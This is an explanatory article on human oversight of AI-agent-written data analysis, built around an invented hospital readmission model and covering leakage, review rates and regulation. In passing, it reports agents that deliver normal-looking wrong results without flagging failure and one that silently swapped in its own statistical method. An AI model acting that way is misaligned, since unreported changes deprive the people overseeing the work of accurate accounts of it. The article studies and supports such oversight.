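# Human oversight of AI-written machine learning and data analysis

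## How AI agents carry out an analysis

Data analysis means drawing conclusions from recorded observations. It often uses machine learning, in which a computer fits a model (a mathematical rule with adjustable numbers) to past cases and applies it to new ones. Data scientists, statisticians, researchers and business analysts used to write the code for this work, but AI agents now write much of it. An agent is an AI model that writes and runs code, reads the output and continues by itself until it judges the task done. The practitioner, the person responsible for the result, may see only the finished report. Human oversight concerns what the practitioner must see, know and be able to do to find the errors that matter.

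An agent is a language model with access to tools. The model writes a piece of code, and a separate program runs it and adds the output, such as a table, a number or an error message, to the model's input for the next piece. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave each agent a Python session, a command line and a file editor, and capped each run at 250 messages or 60 minutes. Each agent received a data set, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and returned code and a written report without human intervention.

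Other agents do less on their own. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agent systems, describes a range of autonomy, from agents that turn one request into one database query to agents that propose what to analyse. Towards the upper end, agents write their own queries and choose which sources to combine, and no human inspects each action.

### An invented example

A hospital wants to predict, at discharge, which patients will need to be readmitted within 30 days, so that nurses can phone the ones at highest risk. The example and its numbers are invented. The hospital has records of 10,000 stays by 7,000 patients, and 1,000 of the stays (10%) led to a readmission. An analyst gives an agent access to the records and a one-sentence request. The agent returns a model, a short report and a headline AUC of 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

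### From the request to a table of data

The agent first has to turn "readmission within 30 days" into a yes-or-no column. The phrase is ambiguous for some patients. One returns on day 12 for a planned chemotherapy session. Another dies at home on day 9, which a naive rule would count as a good outcome because the patient was never readmitted. A third goes to a different hospital, whose records the agent cannot see. If the request gives no rule for these cases, the agent decides them in its code, often in a single line. The choice between "<" and "≤" also determines whether day 30 counts.

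In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 7,802 treated eyes, for which the correct results were known from a published analysis. In six runs where the agent wrote its own plan, it used a strict inequality in an eligibility rule and so excluded 184 eyes that fell exactly on the cutoff, leaving 5,794 instead of the reference analysis's 5,978. Because all six runs contained the same mistake, a practitioner who repeated the analysis and compared the counts would have found no discrepancy. The mistake largely disappeared when the researchers supplied a plan that spelled out who was eligible.

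The agent may also decide to keep only each patient's first stay. If two records have the same date, for instance after a transfer between wards, the sorting method determines which one counts as first. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a test of code from six language models, traced part of the variation between results to this kind of tie-breaking. Those models wrote their code in one attempt and, unlike an agent, could not run and revise it.

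The agent next assembles the data. Hospital records sit in separate tables for admissions, laboratory results, prescriptions and bills, and the agent joins them by matching rows that share a key, such as a stay number. An inner join keeps only rows with a match in both tables, so joining admissions to blood tests drops every patient who never had one. A join also repeats a stay for each matching row, so a patient with twelve blood tests counts twelve times. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar faults in agents' work on benchmark tasks. One inner join lost a whole year of data. In another task, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side but merged them with no rule for pairing the rows, which produced a well-formed table of 25 rows instead of five.

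The agent computes features, the input variables of the model, from the joined table. Here they might include age, length of stay, the number of stays in the past year and the last sodium reading. Every feature should be available at prediction time, here the moment of discharge. If a reading is missing, the agent can delete the stay, fill in an average or add a marker showing that nobody took the reading. These choices can lead to different models because doctors order more tests for sicker patients, so a missing test gives some information about how sick the patient was.

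Bertran and colleagues left it to their agents to clean the data, handle missing values, transform and select variables, and choose the form of the model and the estimation method. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, name the uncertainty from such choices as a key reason many data-driven findings are hard to replicate. Poor documentation adds to the difficulty. Most agent systems assume fairly clean, well-documented inputs, according to *LongDA* (2026), a benchmark for analyses that depend on long documents. A hospital's data would not meet that assumption if the code 9 meant "unknown" in one table and "transferred" in another.

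### Splitting the data and fitting the model

A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit its training data almost perfectly, including random quirks that won't recur in new data. Statisticians call this overfitting. It makes a good score on the training data weak evidence of how the model will perform on new data, so analysts hold some data back for testing.

The data are usually split into three parts. The agent in the hospital example might fit its models to 6,000 stays, the training data, and use another 2,000, the validation data, to compare the models and adjust their settings. The remaining 2,000 are test data, which it should use only once, at the end, to estimate how the chosen model will perform on new cases. Validation scores can't provide this estimate, because if the agent tries fifty models and keeps the one with the best score, that score is partly due to luck and will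 tend to be too high. Test scores become unreliable in the same way if the agent uses the test set repeatedly. Bertran and colleagues point to theoretical work on how repeated interaction with one data set can produce overfitting even when no single step looks unsound. An agent interacts with data in this way when it repeatedly runs code, reads the score and revises its analysis.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of limited data. The agent could divide the 8,000 stays outside the test set into five groups of 1,600, fit the model on four groups, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been held out once. The average of the five scores replaces the single validation score, and their spread gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on how the stays were divided.

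The agent also chooses how to split the data into training and test sets. It can assign stays at random, keep all of a patient's stays together, or train on earlier years and test on later ones. Because the 10,000 stays come from only 7,000 patients, a random split by stay puts some patients in both sets. This is one way leakage can occur, which is the use of information that would be unavailable for a new case.

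Agents automate model fitting more readily than any other part of an analysis. A typical agent tries a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, then a method that combines many small decision trees, and searches through settings for each. The agent's methods may differ from those the practitioner expected. In an account published by Boston University, the lead statistician on more than thirty cardiology studies described checking an AI-written pipeline by hand. The model had replaced established methods with its own approach, based on a web search, without reporting the change.

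### What an AUC of 0.91 measures

A readmission model gives each stay a risk score. The AUC (area under the curve, after the graph from which analysts first computed it) is the chance that a random stay that led to readmission has a higher score than a random stay that did not, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of the stay that led to readmission and s₋ is the score of the other. If 200 of the 2,000 test stays led to readmission and 1,800 did not, there are 200 × 1,800 = 360,000 such pairs. An AUC of 0.91 means the model ranked about 327,600 of them correctly.

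Analysts prefer the AUC to plain accuracy when the outcome is rare. In this hospital, a model that predicts "no readmission" for every patient is right 90% of the time but useless, and its AUC is 0.5. But the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Halving every risk score would leave it unchanged, even though a patient with a true risk of 40% would then have a score of 20%. The AUC also does not determine how high a score should be before a nurse calls the patient. With an AUC of 0.91, a plausible cut-off would catch 160 of the 200 readmissions but also flag 270 of the other 1,800 stays, so more than 60% of the nurses' calls would go to patients who would not be readmitted.

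The hospital cannot tell from the figure alone whether the model will do as well on next month's patients. That depends on how the agent defined the target, built the features and divided the stays, none of which the analyst has seen yet.

### Predicting an outcome and estimating an effect

Suppose the model assigns higher risk to patients for whom staff arranged home nursing. The prediction may be sound, since staff arrange nursing for frail patients, who return more often. But this does not show that home nursing causes readmissions, and a manager who cancelled it to reduce them might well increase them. To estimate the effect of home nursing, an analyst must estimate what would have happened to the same patients without it. That requires assigning nursing at random, or comparing patients with and without nursing who were alike in the other respects that influence both nursing and readmission.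 A high score on held-out data cannot establish the effect, because the records never show the same patient both with and without nursing.

The rules for choosing variables also differ between prediction and estimation. In prediction, a variable is useful if it is available at prediction time and improves performance on held-out data. When the aim is to estimate an effect or an association, adding a variable can change what the estimate means. The researchers in the eye study gave the agent a plan that excluded the number of injections from the statistical model and explained why, but several runs included it anyway. The reference analysis had found that every five extra letters read on the eye chart at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by about 43%. In two of the runs that included the number of injections, the estimate fell to about 26%, which also looks like an ordinary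 result.

### Why working code is not enough

Software developers test a function by running it on an input for which they know the correct output and comparing the results. Such a test could confirm that the hospital's code counts 21 days from 12 March to 2 April, but not that planned chemotherapy visits belong in the target, because that depends on what the hospital wants the model for. No one can write the correct AUC into a test beforehand either, because the purpose of the analysis is to find it.

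To measure how often this gap matters, Yan and colleagues audited 580 zero-scoring runs from three benchmarks. The runs came from DS-STAR, an agent system that repeatedly verifies its own work. In 405 of them (69.8%), or 38% of all 1,054 tasks, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. These figures come from one system running on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and should not be assumed to hold for stronger models. However, the most common fault was selecting the wrong data or the wrong scope, which does not stop code from running normally.

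An error can also make a result look better. In one run of the eye study, the agent worked in Python, where the reference analysis had used R, and cut the follow-up records into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. Concordance, a measure closely related to the AUC but used for data on the time until an event, was 0.867, compared with 0.749 in the reference analysis. No error message appeared, and someone reading only the output would have thought the model was stronger. The agent did not test whether the data met the assumptions of its statistical model in any of the original runs, but it did so in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers later asked for such checks.

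### Practice in late 2026

*Data Science in the Age of AI* (Linacre, 2026) is by a data scientist with over a decade of experience, whose main project is Splink, a software library for linking records. He writes that the daily work looked much the same in 2023 as in 2013, but that he barely wrote a line of code in the year to August 2026. His job is now to design feedback loops in which an agent runs code to produce new evidence and uses that evidence to check its progress. One agent spent an hour finding a 25% speed-up that needed 15 additional lines of code. A research project on matching names that sound alike took about 20 prompts, and he estimates that it replaced at least two weeks of human work.

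Linacre's rule is that a stronger feedback loop makes it safe to delegate a larger task. Several of his examples had very strong feedback loops, such as an existing test suite or an older version of the software whose answers the new version had to match. The hospital has no earlier readmission model to match, so by this rule its analyst should hand over the work in smaller pieces.

*agentic scientist*, a web page on coding agents in research, cites a May 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists by Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers. Of these scientists, 81% had tried a chatbot, but only 20% had adopted a coding agent.

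AI companies are much further along. OpenAI published figures on its own researchers in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise does not measure capability alone. In OpenAI's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. These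 are all AI research tasks, and a hospital's records pose other difficulties.

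## What staying in the loop requires

The hospital's analyst now has to decide whether nurses should start using the readmission model. Saying that she is "in the loop" describes only her position in the process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists three such positions: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. People devised these categories for classifiers, which give a human one output to accept or reject. An agent makes many choices before it produces a result for someone to review. It may need the analyst's approval to install a software package, yet count planned chemotherapy as a readmission without her approval.

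Here, a practitioner is in the loop if the work cannot go past certain points without a human decision. Oversight is effective if it finds and corrects the errors that would change the conclusion or the decisions based on it. The practitioner's role is to check an analysis well enough to find such errors, decide whether it may proceed or go into use, and answer for that decision. This role requires the power to change or stop the work.

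### Approving, monitoring, reviewing, verifying and being accountable

The role combines five things that are easy to confuse. Approving means giving permission for a step or a result. Monitoring means watching work while it runs, ready to step in. Reviewing means examining work to judge it, and verifying means checking a particular claim against evidence other than the agent's own account. Being accountable means having to explain and justify the result afterwards.

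An analyst who approves forty commands without reading them is in the loop, because the agent cannot continue without her, but she has reviewed nothing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of that coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove inattention, since most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even reading all forty commands might not have helped the analyst much. Permission prompts are suited to checking whether a command could do damage, and a mistake in the analysis, such as an inner join that drops every patient without a blood test, damages nothing on the computer.

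The analyst approves a step only if the agent waits for her decision before taking it. Otherwise, she is monitoring. Suppose she watches the agent's messages and sees that it is deleting hospital stays with no sodium reading, but says nothing. She has not approved the deletion, because the agent would have gone ahead even if she had been away. If she later stops the agent because it keeps repeating a failed command, she has monitored it well, but she has not reviewed the analysis until she examines the code and results.

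A reviewer can also read code thoroughly without verifying its results. The analyst might read every line that computes "number of stays in the past year" and find the logic sound, but the count will still be wrong if the hospital records a transfer between wards as a new stay. She would discover this only by comparing a few patients' counts with their records. Verification is harder when the agent writes tests for its code and they all pass. Those tests verify the code only where they are based on something other than the agent's understanding of the task, because an agent that misread the request will probably write tests that repeat the mistake.

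Accountability can fall on someone who has done none of this. A head of department may sign the report without access to the database. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on drone oversight. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. The reverse also happens when a junior colleague verifies every number and finds a serious error, but nobody has to listen.

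### Four conditions on the overseer

A group of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what must be true of a person for oversight to reduce risk. They propose four conditions, which they regard as necessary and jointly sufficient:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
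- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that any normal mind would wander lacks it.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly. An analyst who needs an impressive AUC by Friday has a reason not to look too hard.

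On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This separates moral responsibility from accountability. An analyst who had no means of discovering an error is not morally responsible for it, even though the hospital will ask her to explain it. She may still be responsible for signing if she could have refused and knew she did not understand the analysis.

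Sterz and colleagues also note that accountability can strengthen or weaken oversight. A person who expects to justify a decision may pay closer attention, but may also let a doubtful output stand if overriding the system means filing a report.

The definition leaves open how much knowledge or power is sufficient. The paper presents this as a strength, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. But a hospital could not use the definition to determine beforehand whether its analyst knows enough. To do that, it has to trace the steps from an error to its correction and check which of them might fail.

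### The argument in six premises

The claim that a person in the loop makes an analysis trustworthy depends on six premises. If any is false, an error can remain in the analysis.

1. The consequential choices reach the reviewer. If they do not, she judges an analysis with its most important parts missing. The hospital's report might give the AUC without mentioning the patients whom the agent dropped.
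2. The reviewer knows enough to judge them. Otherwise she sees the choice but cannot tell that it is wrong. If she does not know that the hospital enters some diagnosis codes weeks after discharge, a feature that counts those codes will look reasonable to her.
3. The reviewer looks when it matters. An expert who skims the one file that contains the error gains nothing from her expertise.
4. Looking exposes the error, and the reviewer recognises it. Some errors are invisible in the material she reads, such as a code whose meaning differs between two tables. Others are in plain sight, like "<" where the plan needed "≤", and she reads past them.
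5. The reviewer can change or stop the work. Without this power, she may find the error and watch the hospital use the model anyway because the nurses' new rota starts on Monday.
6. Errors are visible in the single analysis under review. Suppose colleagues ran the agent twenty times to estimate the effect of home nursing, each time with a slightly different request, and sent her the run with the largest effect. Every choice in that run may be defensible. The fault lies in the selection, which she cannot detect however carefully she reads.

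Most of these requirements have counterparts in the conditions of Sterz and colleagues. For example, the power to change the work corresponds to their condition of causal power, and whether the reviewer looks depends on self-control and intentions. The sixth requirement has no clear counterpart, because their conditions concern a person in one decision situation.

Moderate weaknesses at several stages of review can combine to let most errors through. Suppose a reviewer is shown the choices behind 80% of errors, knows enough to judge 80% of those choices, looks properly at 80% of the ones she can judge, and recognises 80% of the errors she looks at. She finds 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of all errors.

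### How far review lowers the share of errors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. Such a person can fail in two ways, by missing a real problem or by raising an alarm over sound work. Three numbers therefore determine what a round of review achieves: the share of analyses that contain an important error (e), the share of those that the reviewer rejects, known as the detection rate (d), and the share of sound analyses that she rejects by mistake, known as the false-alarm rate (f). Among the analyses she accepts, the share with an error is

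e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of all analyses that she accepts but are wrong, and the denominator is the share she accepts, right or wrong.

If e = 0.30, d = 0.40 and f = 0.10, then 30 of every 100 analyses are wrong, and the reviewer rejects 12 of those and accepts 18. Of the 70 sound analyses, she rejects 7 and accepts 63. So 18 of the 81 analyses she accepts are wrong, which is about 22%, down from 30% before review. An initial share of 30% is not extreme, since the agent system that Yan and colleagues audited delivered normal-looking wrong results in 38% of its benchmark tasks.

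The same calculation is simpler with the ratio of wrong to sound analyses, which review multiplies by (1 − d)/(1 − f), here 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If d and f are equal, the ratio stays the same, so a reviewer who rejects 40% of all analyses at random catches 40% of the errors but leaves the same share of errors among the analyses she accepts. With the 10% false-alarm rate in this example, the reviewer would have to catch about 89% of the errors to bring their share down to 5%.

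False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If only 50 of 1,000 analyses are wrong, the same reviewer rejects 20 of those and 95 of the sound ones. More than four in five of her objections are then mistaken, and her colleagues may stop taking them seriously.

The formula also treats all errors as equally easy to find. Suppose that 10 of the 30 wrong analyses contain obvious errors, which the reviewer always catches, and the other 20 contain silent errors, which raise no warning and leave a plausible result. If she catches only 2 of those 20, her detection rate is still 40%, but all 18 errors she misses are silent. A second reviewer with the same abilities then checks the 81 accepted analyses. If he also caught 40% of the errors, the share of accepted analyses that are wrong would fall to 16%. But he catches only 10% of them, because they are all silent, and he also rejects 10% of the sound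 analyses, so the share stays at 22%. Adding a reviewer helps only if that person can find errors that the first one misses.

These figures assume that nobody uses a rejected analysis. In practice the agent usually revises and resubmits it. Some revisions will fail to fix the fault or will introduce new ones, and a wrong analysis then has another chance to pass.

### What developers do when they supervise agents

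Many discussions of oversight assume that the human watches the agent and inspects its work. To find out what people actually do, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Sixteen used agents several times a week or more, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The interviewer let the developers define oversight for themselves.

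Much of the oversight took place before the agent began. Developers wrote standing instructions for it and listed actions it must never take, although some kept the default settings. They also planned the work with the agent, drafting a design and dividing it into small pieces they could test separately. One developer had learned not to leave the agent entirely on its own, because it would make a technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later.

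The developers rarely monitored the agent while it worked. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and they relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that small tasks finished so quickly that watching didn't seem worthwhile. When developers stepped in, correcting the agent midway was often unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

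The developers put more effort into reviewing the finished code, adjusting it to the stakes. One who was working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Developers repeatedly found it slow to understand code they had not written, and they had to review the code again after each fix because the agent might have changed other parts too.

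To cope with the volume, they took the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries and outputs for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line, but added, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

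Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. But the shortcuts are riskier in data analysis, where an agent can follow a plan faithfully and still choose which patients to count without saying so, and where there is often no correct answer to test against. The developer working in Go looked at the code but didn't know enough to judge it. An analyst who accepts an unfamiliar statistical method because the output looks normal is in the same position. Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the work is right, but all six runs in the eye study made the same mistake.

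Interviews with 17 frequent users cannot show how common these habits are, and the researchers did not measure how many errors went unnoticed because of the shortcuts. The developers also delegated fairly small tasks, so the findings may not hold for agents that work unattended for hours. But the developers were experienced and worked at well-resourced companies, and a hospital analyst with less time and less programming experience is unlikely to check more than they did.

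### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021) raises a more general objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, such as tools that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

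Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect. A person who approves everything is enough to satisfy a restriction on solely automated decisions. Letting people override an algorithm does not guarantee better decisions, because they often accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. The policies on meaningful involvement mostly seek to give people authority, an explanation of the algorithm, and the habit of weighing all the evidence. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and in which people still relied too much on algorithms after training.

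He also objects that oversight can make matters worse by making a poor system acceptable. Because a human will check the output, an agency may adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise reject, and it can blame that human when something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

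Green's evidence does not transfer directly to data analysis. A judge can't check a risk score against a defendant's future, but an analyst can read the agent's code, count the rows and refit the model. Green also reports that child-welfare staff in one American county overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and he leaves open how much oversight could improve. Sterz and colleagues likewise find the research mixed. But Green's point about blame still largely applies. If the hospital gives its analyst an afternoon to approve a model that took thousands of lines of code, her signature does more to shield the hospital from blame than to protect patients.

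He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could review and approve the justification. In terms of the formula, the agency would need evidence about d and f before relying on review to reduce e.

### Requirements in the EU's AI Act

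Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The high-risk category includes certain uses in areas such as credit and public services. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output). They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

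According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate.

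It is unclear whether the hospital's model would count as high-risk. Guidance from the European Commission classes a system as high-risk if it evaluates people's eligibility for preventive screening. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside that use case, unless someone uses its output to prioritise people, exclude them or otherwise influence access. The hospital wants to use the model's scores to choose whom to phone, which looks like prioritising. A general coding agent may fall outside the high-risk category even when the model it builds falls inside. This is because, according to the law firm William Fry, classification under the Commission's draft guidelines depends mainly on the purpose that the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and advertising.

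Even for a high-risk model, Article 14 concerns oversight during use. The overseer might be a nurse who sees one patient's score and can decide to ignore it. She cannot tell from that score that the agent dropped a group of patients when it built the model, so the analyst has to review how the agent built the model before it is used.

Scholars have also questioned whether anyone can enforce the requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and so does too little about design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, an overseer who is aware of automation bias may still have only ninety seconds for each case.

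### Effective challenge in American banks

American bank supervisors have long used a stricter idea of review, called effective challenge. Many descriptions of it still cite SR 11-7, a 2011 document, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced it. Effective challenge is critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. The challengers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes.

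The guidance also recommends outcomes analysis, which means comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. This can reveal errors that no one could find by reading code. If the hospital followed the guidance, the analyst would compare predicted and actual readmissions among patients discharged after the model was finished.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, but traditional statistical models and other AI models remain in scope. The guidance therefore seems to cover a credit-scoring regression written by an agent, but not the agent itself. The bank must decide how to control the agent, although according to KPMG (2026) the agencies plan to request information on generative and agentic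 models.

### Analyst and assurer in the British civil service

The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) is the British civil service's guidance on analysis of every kind, from spreadsheets to machine learning. It divides the work among four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst carries it out and checks it, an assurer reviews those checks and adds others where needed, and an approver scrutinises the work of the analyst and the assurer. One person may hold several roles on a small job, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The amount of assurance should be proportionate to the complexity of the work and the harm an error could do.

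The book also divides checking into verification, which establishes that an analysis meets its specification, and validation, which establishes that it suits its intended use. If the nurses needed to know only about unplanned returns to hospital, a model that predicted every return, as specified, would pass verification but fail validation.

When an agent does the analysis, the practitioner directing it is more naturally seen as the analyst than as the assurer, so someone else has to be the assurer. Treating the agent as the analyst would let one person satisfy the rule that the two roles be separate, but the AQuA Book requires an individual to be accountable for each role. The analyst's duties also include designing the approach and agreeing it with the commissioner, and a practitioner who wrote the request, approved the plan and steered the agent has done much of that work.

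The book describes a training exercise at the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero in which staff learn the department's quality-assurance procedures by examining a deliberately sabotaged model. The exercise could also help estimate how well such an assurer would do. The organisers know which faults they planted, so they could count how many each person finds and estimate d for faults of that kind. Including a few unsabotaged models in the same session would let them estimate f.

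## Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model is built or tested using information that would be unavailable for a new case, such as information from the future or from the test cases themselves. It causes no error message, and the test score is usually too high. The organisers of an oversight exercise might well plant such a leak.

Whether a feature leaks depends on when the model makes its prediction. Length of stay is a legitimate feature in a model that predicts at discharge, when the hospital knows how long the patient stayed, but it would leak in a model that predicts at admission. To tell whether a column leaks, an agent has to know when the hospital will run the model and when staff record each value, and a one-sentence request may mention neither.

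### Kapoor and Narayanan's survey

Researchers made this mistake long before agents wrote their code. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) describes a 2023 survey by Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that found 294 affected papers in 17 scientific fields. Their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The list draws on 41 papers that reported such errors. One found leakage in 156 of 171 legal studies, and another found that 48 of 71 clinical epidemiology studies had used test data to select features. These shares do not show how common leakage is across science, because the list includes only papers that found it.

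Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined four papers that compared machine learning with logistic regression for predicting civil war. Leakage invalidated the main findings of all four, and no reader could have caught the errors from the papers alone. After correction, the complex models did not perform substantively better than decades-old logistic regression.

Their taxonomy sorts eight types of leakage into three groups. In the first, the analyst has not kept training and test data fully separate. In the second, the model uses features it should not have, such as a stand-in for the outcome. In the third, the test data come from a different population than the one the researchers make claims about.

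### Preparing the data before the split

Many preparation steps use values computed from the whole dataset. For example, the agent might fill in a missing sodium reading with the average. If it computes that average before setting the test data aside, the test patients' readings influence the data it uses to train the model.

Selecting features before the split is more serious, because it uses the outcomes of the test stays. Suppose the hospital's table contained 500 columns of random numbers, and the agent kept the 20 that correlated best with readmission across all 10,000 stays. Those correlations would be due to chance, but they would also hold in the test stays, because the agent used those stays to choose the columns. The model would then seem to predict readmission from random numbers. If the agent had chosen the columns using only the training stays, the chance correlations would not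 carry over to the test stays, and the AUC would be about 0.5.

Analysts sometimes add artificial cases of a rare outcome to help a model fit it. One popular method, SMOTE, creates each artificial case by blending a real case with a similar one. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, tested it on a public data set of 7,043 telephone customers, some of whom had cancelled their contracts. Applying SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets raised the F1 score by an average of 13.1 percentage points across ten kinds of model. F1 combines the share of cancellations that a model finds with the share of its predicted cancellations that are correct. About 36% of the artificial training rows were blends that included test rows. When Roy kept the same faulty order but gave extra weight to real cancellations instead of creating artificial ones, the score did not rise comparably.

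### Duplicated records

If a row appears in both the training and the test data, a model can get it right from memory. Let q be the share of test rows that are copies of training rows, and let a be the model's accuracy on rows it has not seen. A model that has memorised the copies gets all of them right, plus a share a of the others, so

measured accuracy = q + (1 − q)a

If the share of copies is q = 0.2 and the model's true accuracy is a = 0.70, the measured accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.76. The inflation is q(1 − a), here 0.06, so duplicates raise the scores of weaker models more and narrow the measured gap between weak and strong ones. With the same share of copies, a model with a true accuracy of 0.50 would score 0.60, and one at 0.95 would score 0.96.

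The formula gives the worst case, since many models memorise imperfectly. If the model got only 80% of the copies right, its measured accuracy would be 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.72. The analyst can remove the effect by deleting the copied rows from the test set and scoring the model again.

A reviewer first has to establish that repeated rows are copies of the same record. Roy found 22 rows in the telephone data that duplicated others in everything but the customer number, which was unique to each row, so the matching rows belonged to different customers. Eighteen combinations of features also appeared with both outcomes. An agent that deleted every repeated row would have removed real cases, including some of the hardest to predict.

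### The same person in training and test data

A patient's records from two hospital stays share her age, address and chronic illnesses, even though they aren't duplicates. A flexible model can in effect identify her from this combination and predict from what happened after her other stays in the training data. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) recommends that whatever will be new when people use the model also be new in the test data. If the model will serve new patients, all of a patient's records belong on the same side of the train-test split, and if it will serve new hospitals, the analyst has to hold out whole hospitals for testing.

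The same rule determines how much evidence there is. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent cases for a claim about new people. They also warn that repeating a wrong split does not help. An agent could divide the hospital's stays at random a hundred times and get almost the same AUC each time, because every division would put some patients on both sides. The analyst might take this stability as a sign of accuracy.

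The hospital's case is less clear-cut, because some of next month's patients will have stayed there before. A patient's earlier stays are legitimately available at discharge, but her later ones are not, and a random split can put her June stay in the training data and her March stay in the test data. Training on earlier months and testing on later ones lets the model use earlier stays and excludes later ones. Keeping all of a patient's stays in either the training data or the test data is stricter, and tests how the model performs on people the hospital has never seen.

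### Inputs recorded after the outcome

A feature can leak the outcome even if the data are split perfectly. Hospital tables describe stays as they look today, after staff have added bills, corrected diagnoses and notes on what happened later. The agent works with all of these fields, but many would have been empty at discharge. Some record the outcome almost directly, such as a bill for the second admission. Others are only consequences of the outcome and are harder to recognise.

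Held-out test data can reveal overfitting but not this kind of leakage. A column that staff filled in after the outcome predicts the outcome as well in the test data as in the training data, so the score stays high until the hospital runs the model on patients whose outcomes have not happened yet.

### Test data unlike the intended population

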